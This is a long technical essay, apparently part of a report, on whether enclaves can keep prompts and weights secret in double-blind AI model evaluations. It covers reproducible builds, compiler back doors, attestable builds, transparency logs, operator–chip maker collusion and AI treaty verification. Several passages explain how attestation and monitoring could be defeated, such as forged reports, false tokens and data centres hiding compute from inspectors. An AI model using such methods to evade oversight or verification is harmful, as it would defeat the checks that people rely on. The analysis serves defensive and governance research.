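A single component that doesn't build reproducibly changes the hash of the whole image. Arko and Asad consider this a serious practical obstacle, though they have a reason to stress it because they develop an alternative to reproducible builds. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) adds that repeating a build requires the full set of tools and about as much computing power as the original build. Both problems are easier to handle for an evaluation than for most software, because the parties can agree on one version of the enclave's software and build it once.

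### Three parties rebuild an enclave

Suppose a developer, an evaluator and a university agree on the source code for an enclave. Each builds it on its own computers and computes the measurement that the enclave should report. All three get the same hash. The evaluator then requests an attestation report from the enclave, finds that hash in it, and knows that the enclave loaded the software they all built.

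Now suppose the cloud operator adds a back door that copies the prompts. The altered software has a hash beginning b94f, which the operator publishes as the reference value. An evaluator who relied on this value would find that the report matched it. The developer might help the operator by claiming to have got b94f as well. But the university's build still gives 7c1e, and as Trask and colleagues point out, one rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitute. It doesn't matter that the operator and the developer outnumber the university, because anyone who doubts its result can repeat the build.

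The mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since the university may have used the wrong compiler version. Somebody has to compare the two binaries to find out what differs.

If each of $k$ rebuilders independently fails to notice or report a substitute with probability $q$, all of them fail with probability $q^k$. With three rebuilders who each fail one time in ten, a substitute would go unreported one time in a thousand. Extra rebuilders therefore make the system safer, whereas every extra chip that a verifier accepts gives an attacker one more key to steal. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but rebuilders who all use the same corrupted compiler will fail together.

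Rebuilding works well against an attack on the build server. *Attestable Build Chain* (Muto and Suzaki, 2026) cites the SolarWinds case, in which intruders added malicious code during compilation and left the stored source clean. Anyone who had compiled the clean source elsewhere would have got a different binary, but the source was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't try. Muto and Suzaki object that reproducible builds compare only the outputs and don't show what ran during the build. An evaluator can mostly accept this limitation, because the output is what the enclave will run.

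### When a private key is one of the inputs

Outsiders couldn't repeat the builds of the Gemini pilot's operating system because the inputs included private signing keys. Call the part of the image that anyone can build $B$. The publisher signs it with a private key $sk$, which gives the signature $\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, H(B))$, and stores the signature in the image. The enclave then measures

$$m = H(B \,\|\, \sigma).$$

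An outsider can build $B$ but can't produce $\sigma$ without the key, and so can't calculate $m$. The publisher can't solve this by releasing the key, because anyone could then sign malicious software in the publisher's name.

Module signing causes a similar problem in Linux. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can load extra pieces called modules while running, such as device drivers, and can refuse any module that lacks a valid signature. If module signing is on and the builder doesn't supply a key, the standard build generates a new key pair, signs the modules with the private key and puts the public key in the kernel. Two people who build the same source this way therefore get different kernels as well as different signatures.

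One remedy is to take the measurement before signing, so that $m = H(B)$. The standard format for signed boot programs on PCs already allows this, because its hash skips the part of the file that holds the signature. The skipped part must not affect how the software behaves. Otherwise an operator could hide something there without changing the measurement, as an insider could have done with the configuration files in the WhatsApp system.

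The publisher can also release the signature as a separate file, which is safe because a signature isn't secret. An outsider builds $B$, attaches the published $\sigma$ and gets exactly the same image as the publisher. Debian, a Linux distribution, handles its kernel signatures in roughly this way. The outsider still needs the publisher to release the signature, but doesn't have to trust the publisher's account of what is in $B$.

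A list of hashes could replace the signatures on kernel modules. The build would compile the modules and put a hash of each one in the kernel, which would then load only modules on the list. This requires no key, so anyone could repeat the build. Thomas Weißschuh, a kernel developer, proposed patches for such a list, and they went through several rounds of review in 2025. An evaluator relying on this method should check that the kernel includes it. The main drawback is that the list can't cover modules compiled later. This is a minor problem for an enclave, which needs only a fixed set of modules, but the builder would have to compile NVIDIA's GPU driver along with the kernel.

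Trask and colleagues don't say what Google's keys sign, so it is hard to tell which remedy would suit Google's operating system. None of the remedies would require Google to give up a key.

### Whether the compiler is honest

A rebuilder trusts the compiler to translate the source faithfully. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described an attack that shows why reading the compiler's source code isn't enough to justify this trust.

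1. The attacker changes a compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker changes it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both of these changes.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source, installs the resulting binary and restores the original source.

The source is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the installed binary gets another compiler with both back doors. If the developer, the evaluator and the university all downloaded this compiler, the hashes of their builds would match each other and the attestation report, even though the enclave contained a back door that appears in nobody's source code.

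David Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling, and set it out fully in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. Write $X(s)$ for the binary that compiler $X$ produces from source $s$. Suppose that a compiler $A$ is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source $s_A$ with itself, so that $A = A(s_A)$. The tester takes an unrelated compiler $T$ and computes

$$C_1 = T(s_A), \qquad C_2 = C_1(s_A).$$

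$C_1$ will not be bit-for-bit identical to $A$, because $T$ generates different machine code. But $C_1$ and $A$ should *behave* identically, since both come from $s_A$, and should therefore produce the same binary when they compile $s_A$. If the build is deterministic and $A$ has not been tampered with, $C_2$ equals $A$ exactly. If $A$ contains a back door of Thompson's kind, $C_2$ and $A$ differ, unless $T$ contains a matching back door. Wheeler applied the test to the widely used compiler GCC, with Intel's compiler as $T$.

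$T$ can contain back doors as long as none is designed for $A$, which is a fairly safe assumption if the two compilers have different authors and histories. The test shows only that $A$ matches its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

Another approach is to avoid downloading a compiler. Bootstrapping starts from a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, uses it to build a slightly more capable one, and repeats this until it produces a modern compiler. In 2023 the developers of Guix, another package manager, announced a chain that starts from a 357-byte program. The chain still needs an existing operating system and other software to run on, so a suspicious person would repeat it on several unrelated systems.

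Reproducible builds do not remove the need to trust the processor that the software runs on. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) finds no scalable way to check that a chip matches its published design with the certainty that reproducible builds give for software. Companies can photograph circuit boards during manufacture or take sample chips apart, but these methods are less conclusive. Rebuilders can depend less on any one chip maker by using machines from several, since a back door in an AMD processor is unlikely to corrupt a build in the same way as one in an Intel processor. This doesn't help with the evaluation itself, which has to run on one particular chip.

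### Letting an enclave vouch for the build

If software won't build reproducibly, or few people are willing to repeat the build, an enclave can do the build once and sign a statement about it. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues call this an attestable build (*Attestable builds*, 2025). As Arko and Asad describe the design, a small trusted program in the enclave records a hash of the source, then runs the build in a sandbox. The build needs a sandbox because it can run any code the project's developers put into it, including code that attacks the trusted program. When the build finishes, the trusted program hashes the result and requests an attestation report that covers both hashes.

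A user can check the report in moments without compiling anything, and the developers don't have to make their build deterministic. Hugenroth and colleagues built projects as complex as the compiler Clang without changing the source or the build scripts.

The user needs a way to check that the enclave doing the build was itself running trustworthy software. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first copy of that software with a reproducible build, but leave this for later work. Arko and Asad say that their own tool, Kettle, is already built this way, so anyone can rebuild the builder and check its measurement. An attestable build therefore still depends on a reproducible build, but only of the builder itself.

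Relying on an attestable build also means trusting the chip maker's certificates, its firmware and the physical security of the machine. Someone who rebuilds the software at home can check the result without trusting anybody's attestation key. Arko and Asad write that users of Kettle do not have to trust the operators of the build machines, but they later put physical attacks by the operator out of scope, including those that use a memory interposer. An operator with an interposer could presumably forge a build's report as easily as an evaluation's.

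A forged build report may also do more harm than an attack on a single evaluation. To steal the secrets from one evaluation, an attacker has to attack the machine running it or divert the connection to another machine. An attacker can forge a build report weeks in advance, on any machine the user accepts. Every enclave that later runs the software will then contain the attacker's back door and still produce a genuine attestation report.

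Two independent builders would make this harder. The *Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* paper gives the example of Oak, an open-source Google project that builds its software on both GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Google Cloud. If the build is also reproducible, the two results should be identical, and an attacker would have to corrupt both builders in the same way.

Attestable builds can do one thing that ordinary reproducible builds can't, which is to vouch for secret source code. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named Attestable Audits prototype as far as its method goes, sends private source $S$ and a private build configuration $Conf$ into an enclave. The enclave builds the software, measures the result as $m_B$, and signs a hash of

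$$d = \big(H(S),\; H(Conf),\; m_B\big).$$

The public can see $d$ but not the source. If an auditor has examined the source with hash $H(S)$, an evaluator can confirm that the inference code in the enclave came from that source. The evaluator has to trust the auditor's judgement, but no longer has to trust the developer to build and deploy the same code that it showed the auditor. The builder itself has to be open source and reproducible, or its binaries have to be public.

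Cryptography might eventually remove the need for hardware here. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* proposes a mathematical proof that a given compiler turned a given source into a given binary. Others could check the proof without recompiling the source. Such proofs generally take far more computation to produce than the work they prove, and proving which compiler was used doesn't show that it translates source code faithfully.

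### Public logs and the people who read them

A user can't rebuild and review every update to a large online service. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023) that this is impossible even in principle, because reviewers still find critical flaws in software many years after its release, and cloud services often change every week. They propose keeping a public log of all the code that a confidential service runs, so that anyone who suspects wrongdoing can investigate later.

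The log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't remove or alter them without detection. The operator stores the entries in a Merkle tree by hashing each one, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash remains, which it signs. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the root. The user recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. For $n$ entries, the proof contains about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or 20 for a log of a million.

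Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a cloud operator that wants to spy on one customer, perhaps because a government has ordered it to. The operator directs the customer to an enclave with a malicious version of the service, properly signed and disguised as a security update. If the customer insists on proof that the update is in the log, the operator has to publish the update's hash where any auditor may notice it, and the signed entry identifies who was responsible.

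This deters operators that care about their reputation, but it works less well for a secret benchmark than for a chat service. A chat service that gets caught can fix its software and protect future conversations, but if an evaluator learns a month later that somebody copied its prompts, or a developer learns the same about its weights, they can't be made secret again. Both sides can reduce this risk by waiting, because an evaluation, unlike a service with weekly updates, can use a release that has been in the log for some time and that somebody has rebuilt and reviewed.

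A dishonest log operator could show the victim a log that contains the malicious entry and show everyone else one that doesn't. Users can detect this only by comparing what they see. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that these checks require people other than the operator, such as independent witnesses who sign each new version of the log. Another solution is to run the log itself in an enclave, as Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues did with their prototype on Microsoft's cloud. Users then don't need to compare what they see, but the log depends on the same kind of hardware as the service it is meant to check. Both approaches also need a way to ensure that every relevant release is logged.

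A log entry shows that somebody released a piece of software, not that it is safe. The 2024 transparency framework therefore distinguishes logs according to who has reviewed the code:

- At the lowest level, the company's own staff review the code, sign a statement about the binary and publish the statement in a log. Outsiders can't see the code, but the company can't deny having released it, and users can check that they all have the same version.
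- At the middle level, the company also lets selected outsiders read the source and build it for themselves.
- At the highest level, it publishes the source for everyone.

The framework applies only to software that reviewers can examine and sign a statement about, and that an attestation report can identify. AMD's SEV firmware has public source code but doesn't qualify, because AMD's attestation reports don't identify the firmware's exact contents.

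### The audit of Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute shows how much a log and an outside review can achieve when the source code is secret. The system uses Gemini models in Google's data centres to process personal data from phones. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that this data is unavailable to anyone but the user, "including Google". Before the system's binaries handle any user data, Google publishes their hashes in a ledger.

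Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the public summary of that review, report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on preparing and reviewing the summary. The review did not cover the AMD SEV-SNP platform that most of the system's enclaves run on, the phone apps that use the system, or the internal code of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. The reviewers therefore assumed that AMD's enclaves work, which several of the attacks on SEV-SNP call into question.

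Anderson and colleagues conclude that users are well protected from a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still choose to expose their data. A central service called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and issues a token that other servers rely on. Google could make Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server that copied everything it received. The Gemini pilot had the same weakness, because Google's own service verified the enclave.

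NCC Group regards Google's power here as unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the models, and those chips have to process the data unencrypted. This reasoning applies to the hardware but not to the software. Google could publish source code that others can rebuild and let outsiders check the attestation reports directly. Secretly changing the chips would then be one of the few ways left for Google to abuse that power, and it would be much harder than issuing a false token.

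At the time of the review, anyone could see the hashes in the log, but verifying what was running required access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and people it had approved could do so. Google's instructions for auditors didn't explain how to tell whether a signing key was genuine, so the procedure could succeed with an attacker's key. It was also unclear whether the log covered configuration files that could affect security. Google said it planned to allow outside inspection of attestation in future releases.

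Even the approved auditors had to take some things on trust. To check that a crashing program wouldn't save users' data to a file, they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed the programs, because they didn't have permission to look at the systems themselves. This was reasonable evidence that the normal settings worked, but it couldn't have exposed a company determined to mislead them.

Google has gone further with other software. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system for computing statistics from phone data. Google publishes the system's source code and build instructions, and records approved binaries in Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Outsiders can therefore work out every way the system might process a user's data. A double-blind evaluation needs the code that runs Gemini, which Google has more commercial reason to hide.

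### Layer by layer through an evaluation enclave

The table shows how this applies to an enclave like the Gemini pilot's, assuming that the parties rebuild whatever they can with compilers they have good reason to trust, and check the chip maker's signature themselves. The middle column shows what happens to their trust in whoever built each layer.

| Layer | Trust in the builder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
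| Chip keys and the chip maker's certificates | Untouched | Nobody can establish by rebuilding software who holds a key |
| Processor microcode | Untouched | The source is secret |
| AMD's security firmware, on an AMD machine | Untouched | The attestation report gives version numbers, not a hash |
| Intel's TDX module | Reduced | The source is public and the report contains a hash, but Intel signs the code that takes the measurement |
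| GPU firmware | Untouched | NVIDIA supplies it only as signed binaries |
| Virtual firmware | Removed if outsiders can rebuild it | Google had not published the source of its version by April 2025 |
| Operating system | Removed if outsiders can rebuild it, otherwise reduced | Public source makes a back door harder to hide, even if nobody can match it to the binary |
| GPU driver and libraries | Reduced | NVIDIA's kernel driver is open source, but many of its CUDA libraries are not |
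| Evaluation software | Removed if it builds reproducibly | Both sides can read and rebuild it |
| The developer's inference code | Untouched, or reduced by an attestable build | The evaluator can't rebuild source that it can't see |

The entry for Intel's TDX module may be too favorable. The transparency framework listed the module's builds as reproducible in 2024, but CENSUS found no documentation or tools for reproducing them in 2025. An evaluator could settle the question by building the module and comparing hashes.

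The table omits the model's weights because nobody builds them from source in the ordinary sense. An evaluator could in theory repeat the training, but it would need the developer's data and tens of millions of dollars, and would probably still get slightly different weights. A hash of the weights can show that the developer tested the same model that it sells, as in Attestable Audits, but not how the developer trained it.

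Physical attacks don't appear either, because an operator with a stolen attestation key can simply report the measurement that the three rebuilders have confirmed.

Reproducible builds still make a large difference to the claim that a cloud operator must collude with a chip maker to read protected data. If outsiders could have rebuilt the Gemini pilot's operating system and virtual firmware, checked Intel's signature directly and inspected the inference code, Google could not have read the prompts just by altering its own software. It would have needed help from Intel or NVIDIA, a flaw in their products, or a physical attack on the machine. The claim is therefore plausible only for an enclave whose software outsiders can rebuild, and only if the hardware has no exploitable flaws and resists physical attack.

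Rebuilding can't protect anyone from malicious code in the public source. In 2024 a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems use, turned out to have hidden a back door in its official release files. He had spent about two years gaining the project's trust. Anyone who built the library from those files would have included the back door, and if the build was reproducible, all their hashes would have matched. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it only because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. Evaluators can lower this risk by putting as little software as possible in the enclave, so that there is less code to review.

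## Whether the cloud operator and the chip maker would work together

If an evaluator has rebuilt the enclave's software and checked the chip maker's signature, a cloud operator that can't break the hardware needs the chip maker's help to cheat. Whether the chip maker would help depends on what it stands to gain or lose and whether anyone can force it to.

### Why the two companies might refuse

Trask and colleagues leave the user to judge whether the two companies have enough reason to collude, and don't say what those reasons might be. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in its technology brief *Confidential Computing*, accepts that collusion is possible in theory but thinks it would be "extremely difficult to carry out in practice, let alone keep secret". It recommends enclaves for security-critical applications wherever they are feasible and affordable.

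Both companies have a reputation to protect. Cloud operators sell confidential machines on the promise that they can't look inside, and the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) expects them to compete increasingly on the quality of their attestation. If customers found out that a chip maker had certified one false key, they would have reason to doubt every report from its chips. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, went bankrupt in September 2011, weeks after the public learned that intruders had used its systems to issue false ones. DigiNotar was only careless, and a company that issued false certificates on purpose could expect customers to react at least as harshly.

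Collusion would also require people at two companies to take part and then keep quiet for years. All this seems a lot to risk for one set of test prompts. Let $G$ be the value of the secret to the two companies together, $c$ the cost of the operation, $p$ the chance of exposure, and $L_O$ and $L_H$ what the operator and the hardware company would each lose if exposed. Since one company can pay the other, collusion is profitable if

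$$G - c > p\,(L_O + L_H).$$

Suppose being caught colluding would cost the cloud operator and the chip maker \$10 billion between them, and the chance of being caught is 1 per cent. Colluding to steal a secret would then be profitable only if the secret were worth more than \$100 million, and few benchmarks are worth that much.

### Why they might agree

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on $p$. If the chance of exposure is one in 10,000, a secret worth a little over \$1 million is enough to make collusion worthwhile. A false certificate used once, against one evaluator, leaves so little trace that the evaluator may never have a reason to investigate.

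Collusion could also involve only a few people. One person has to get the certificate issued and another has to divert the evaluator's connection, and neither needs to know what the secret is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblowers as a way to catch states that break an agreement, but calls the effectiveness of such programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. For the same reason, it is unclear how well whistleblowing would expose collusion between a cloud operator and a chip maker.

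The Swiss centre's confidence that collusion would be hard to hide looks a little optimistic, because companies have kept bigger secrets. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The two agencies rigged machines that the company sold to more than 100 countries, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. Some employees and customers became suspicious, but the company went on selling.

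The price of cooperation can also be low. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the US National Security Agency had paid the security company RSA \$10 million under a contract that made a flawed random number generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

Fear of losing customers can deter collusion only if customers are able to leave. The Confidential Computing Consortium warns company boards that relying on one supplier's attestation or key management can create "concentration risk". A customer who left Intel's enclaves would mostly have to choose AMD's, and one who left NVIDIA's GPUs might have to rewrite a lot of software. All three companies remain in this market despite published attacks on their products.

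Enclaves may even weaken one of the operator's reasons to be honest. The Swiss centre writes that an operator that cannot access the data is not responsible if someone compromises it. If courts and customers accept this, an operator that secretly obtained the chip maker's help could cite the enclave in its defence.

The gain $G$ is not always small either. Even a place on a leaderboard is worth some effort to a developer. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that one frontier laboratory tested 27 private variants of a model on the Chatbot Arena ranking and then published the best scorer. A safety test that decides whether a company may release its main product is worth far more than a ranking, and the weights of that product are worth more still. A company that stole a rival's weights would have trouble openly selling a product based on them, but it could study them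 or use them to train its own models, and an intelligence agency that stole them wouldn't need to sell anything.

### Ownership and supply

A chip maker that owns part of the model's developer already has something to gain from the outcome of an evaluation, while one with no such interest would have to be bribed or persuaded to collude. The table lists the main ties, mostly taken from the companies' own announcements. The figure for Google's share of Anthropic comes from a March 2025 New York Times report based on court filings.

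| Companies | Tie | Bearing on an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft held about 27 per cent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another \$250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | The operator gains if an OpenAI model does well |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon had committed \$8 billion by November 2024 and is a major cloud supplier to Anthropic | The same, and on Nitro Amazon is also the chip maker |
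| Google and Anthropic | Google held 14 per cent in early 2025, without voting rights or a board seat | Google is at once an investor, a supplier and a competitor |
| Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI | OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest \$50 billion and NVIDIA \$30 billion | A cloud operator and a GPU maker gain if an OpenAI model does well |
| Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic | In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to \$5 billion and NVIDIA up to \$10 billion | The same for an Anthropic model |
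| NVIDIA and Intel | NVIDIA bought about 4 per cent of Intel for \$5 billion in December 2025, and the two are developing processors together | The makers of the processor and the GPU are less independent |
| AMD and OpenAI | In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10 per cent, as OpenAI buys its chips | A developer could own part of the chip maker |

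The ties between a developer and its suppliers matter most. In a test of an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, Microsoft and NVIDIA would both lose money if the model failed badly. The two of them could defeat the enclave without Intel, so NVIDIA's stake in Intel makes little difference.

Owning shares in another company gives a company a motive to collude but doesn't give it access. NVIDIA can't use a 4 per cent holding in Intel to make Intel sign something. One evaluation will also rarely change a developer's value by much, whereas exposure could damage every part of the chip maker's business.

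In the Gemini pilot, the developer was Google itself, which dealt with Intel and NVIDIA mainly as a very large customer. Google and Intel also designed a networking chip for Google's data centres. Engineers at two such companies are in constant contact, so a request for a special version of firmware might not attract much attention. But close contact can also improve security. Google's engineers spent months examining TDX with Intel's help and in 2023 reported ten flaws, which Intel then fixed.

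OpenMined, which built the system, lists Microsoft and Google among the early funders of PySyft. In both the 2024 trial and the Gemini pilot, it therefore worked in the cloud of a company that had supported it.

### When a government gives the order

A legal order gives even a company with nothing to gain from the secret a reason to comply, because it could be fined or prosecuted for refusing. If the order is secret, the law also helps to keep staff from talking about it.

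The best-known dispute over a forced signature began on 16 February 2016, when a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone would run only software that Apple had signed, and it might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The judge told Apple to provide signed software that removed this limit and let the FBI try passcodes quickly. The software was to contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would run on no other device.

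This is very similar to the special firmware that a chip maker could sign for one server. The FBI needed only one company because it already had the phone. With an enclave, the cloud operator has the machine, so a government would need the operator's help as well as the chip maker's.

Apple refused, arguing that the All Writs Act, a law from 1789, did not give the court this power and that other authorities would soon ask for the same software. One of its managers estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. That gives some idea of how many people have to know about such a project, although Apple would have had to write a good deal of new code, which a false certificate does not require.

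The courts never settled the matter. In a separate case in New York, another magistrate judge ruled that the All Writs Act didn't allow such an order. In late March the FBI told the California court that it had opened the phone without Apple, with help from an outside party. An evaluator can take some comfort from Apple's resistance, but the public could follow the case only because the government had made its demand openly.

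Other demands are secret from the start. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act, the government can require a company to maintain the ability to remove its own encryption, and the company may not reveal the order. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received such an order covering its encrypted backups. Apple withdrew the feature from British users later that month. A cloud operator could also stop offering enclaves in one country, but that would not protect secrets that customers had already sent.

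Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which supplied the cloud and the chips for all three published evaluations, are all headquartered in the United States. The US government can therefore put pressure on every company whose help an attack would need. This matters more to the British and Singaporean institutes than to an American evaluator. The US government also acquired just under 10 per cent of Intel in August 2025. Intel describes the holding as passive, with no seat on the board, and there is no sign that the government has used it to influence Intel's security work.

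France's SecNumCloud scheme sets standards for cloud providers that handle sensitive data. Section 19.6 protects customers from non-European laws, partly by limiting foreign ownership of the provider. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to meet this section, so a French customer who needs that protection has to choose a provider that does meet it.

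### China's complaint against NVIDIA

The Chinese government has its own version of this worry. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had said that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

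NVIDIA denied this at once. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden control would help hackers. As an example he cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws.

The regulator published no technical evidence, and China had an obvious commercial reason to steer its companies towards Chinese chips. But outsiders can't read the source code of NVIDIA's GPU firmware to confirm its denial. The reference to American lawmakers also had a basis. That May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built location verification software that customers could choose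 to install. It used the confidential computing features of NVIDIA's GPUs.

This dispute shows that a government puts little trust in a chip maker's assurances when it regards the company's home country as a rival. Americans reason the same way about Huawei, and few American evaluators would send secret prompts to an enclave whose security depended on Huawei's signature. However, nobody in the dispute accused NVIDIA of forging attestation reports, and a feature that Congress ordered openly would be in every exported chip, not aimed at one evaluator.

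### When the assumption is good enough

Switzerland's and France's cybersecurity agencies reached rather different conclusions within six months of each other. In a revised brief published in May 2025, the Swiss centre sees "no reason not to use" enclaves as far as technical security is concerned, and regards many of the known attacks as still theoretical. Researchers demonstrated the cheap attacks on memory that autumn.

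ANSSI recommends enclaves as an additional layer of protection, for example against other customers on the same machine. But it advises users who consider the cloud operator untrusted or potentially hostile not to rely on enclaves, and to move instead to an operator they trust or to hardware they physically control. ANSSI thinks a hostile operator can defeat this protection without the chip maker's help, so whether the two would collude matters little to its advice.

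The disagreement is partly about what the user fears. Trask and colleagues mainly want to keep benchmark prompts out of training data, and their assumption that the cloud operator and the chip maker do not collude is reasonable for that purpose. It becomes less reasonable as the secret becomes more valuable. The following scale is a judgement based on the evidence above, and none of these sources proposes it.

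| What is at stake | Who gains if the enclave fails | Whether it is safe to assume that the operator and chip maker won't collude |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that could slip into training data by accident | Nobody in particular | Yes, because nobody is trying to break the enclave |
| A benchmark that a developer would like to see in advance | The developer | Usually, because the chip maker gains little and the developer has cheaper ways to raise a score |
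| A safety test that decides whether a model may be released | The developer and its investors | Doubtful if the operator or chip maker is one of the investors |
| The weights of a frontier model | Rival developers and foreign intelligence services | Probably for companies, but not if a government can compel both |
| Compliance with a treaty between rival states | The state under inspection | No |

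For the first two rows, the operator's ability to act alone is a more serious worry than collusion.

### Verification between rival states

Some researchers hope to use enclaves to check that countries keep an agreement on AI. For example, a data centre could prove to inspectors that it runs only approved models without showing them anyone's conversations. Gloria Z (2026) examines this idea in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a fellowship with the technical governance programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence. It published the post on its governance team's website, with a note that the post does not necessarily represent the institute's view.

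Gloria Z contrasts the dishonest operator that commercial enclaves are meant to stop, which wants to cut corners, with a state that wants to train a forbidden model. The state owns or controls the data centre, may have had years of physical access to it, and can put pressure on the chip makers and use its intelligence services. Collusion and secret back doors "may not be so far-fetched" when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake. Depending only on chip makers from one country would therefore probably be unacceptable. Companies have little commercial reason to defend against such an adversary, because their ordinary customers don't face one.

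Even an honest chip maker would not solve the whole problem. An attestation report describes one enclave, and the operator can start another on the same machine that does something else. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, that hides 1 per cent of its capacity. To reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strict training limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, it would need

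$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{0.01 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 116 days. The inspectors would meanwhile receive genuine reports from the other 99 per cent. A double-blind evaluation doesn't have this problem, because the evaluator cares only about the enclave that holds its prompts.

Gloria Z is nevertheless fairly optimistic, describing the security flaws as numerous but fixable and arguing that commercial demand for private AI services will pay for much of the work. The author thinks the hardest remaining question is how to trust the few companies that create and certify the chips' keys.

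Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research organisation RAND, likewise list "untrusted suppliers" among the severe security problems of features built into AI chips. They add that states might have to replace insecure chips altogether. Their answer is to make the chip's own report only one of six kinds of evidence:

- security features in the chips, including confidential computing
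- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Both states would vet the devices that intercept data, and the last three kinds of evidence don't depend on a chip maker's signature. Baker and colleagues think that each of the six could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Miles Brundage of AVERI is an author of both this paper and the report on the Gemini pilot. The two are consistent, since a state preparing to break a treaty would go to far more trouble than a company that wants a better benchmark score.

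## Dividing the remaining trust among more parties

Google alone could have read the prompts in the Gemini pilot, and in each of the two earlier trials a single company could have read both sides' secrets. An evaluator who wants better protection can rearrange the roles so that an attack would require more companies to take part.

Adding a company helps only if an attacker has to get past that company too. If an evaluator accepts a certificate from either of two verifiers, the attacker needs to deceive only the less strict one, so adding the second verifier makes the test less safe. Requiring both certificates forces the attacker to deceive both verifiers, but either one can then delay the test by going offline.

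### A cloud that neither side owns

The obvious change to the Gemini pilot would be to run it in another company's cloud. Google would still supply the weights and the inference code, but the other company would own the machine and sign the operating system. Google could then read the prompts only with that company's help or through a back door in its own code that could get data past an operating system it didn't control. The host would have little use for the safety prompts unless it had invested in the developer, as several large cloud companies have.

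A neutral host would create a new risk for the developer, because whoever owns the machine can fit an interposer to it. In Google's own data centre this put only the prompts at risk, since Google already had the weights, but a neutral host could take both. A small host may also guard its buildings less well than Google does. A developer might accept these risks for a small model like Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but not for its best model.

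### A verifier other than the cloud operator

The evaluator can check the attestation report on its own computer, using the chip makers' certificates, without trusting anyone new. Many evaluators would rather use a service, and since June 2026 they have been able to choose one that Google doesn't run. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Intel's Trust Authority was generally available as a verifier for Confidential Space, the Google environment that the Gemini pilot used. It also announced general support there for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the family that includes the pilot's H100.

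Intel (2026) explains that when a machine has both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, its service checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's attestation service. NVIDIA compares the report with its reference values and sends back a token, which Intel includes in the token it gives the user. An evaluator who uses this service therefore relies on each company to check its own chip, which limits the independence of the checks. However, the evaluator already had to trust both companies, and Google no longer decides whether its own machine is genuine.

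Intel's service issues no token when NVIDIA's is down. Intel therefore offers a version that checks the GPU's report locally. This version still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so the check is more reliable but not more independent of NVIDIA.

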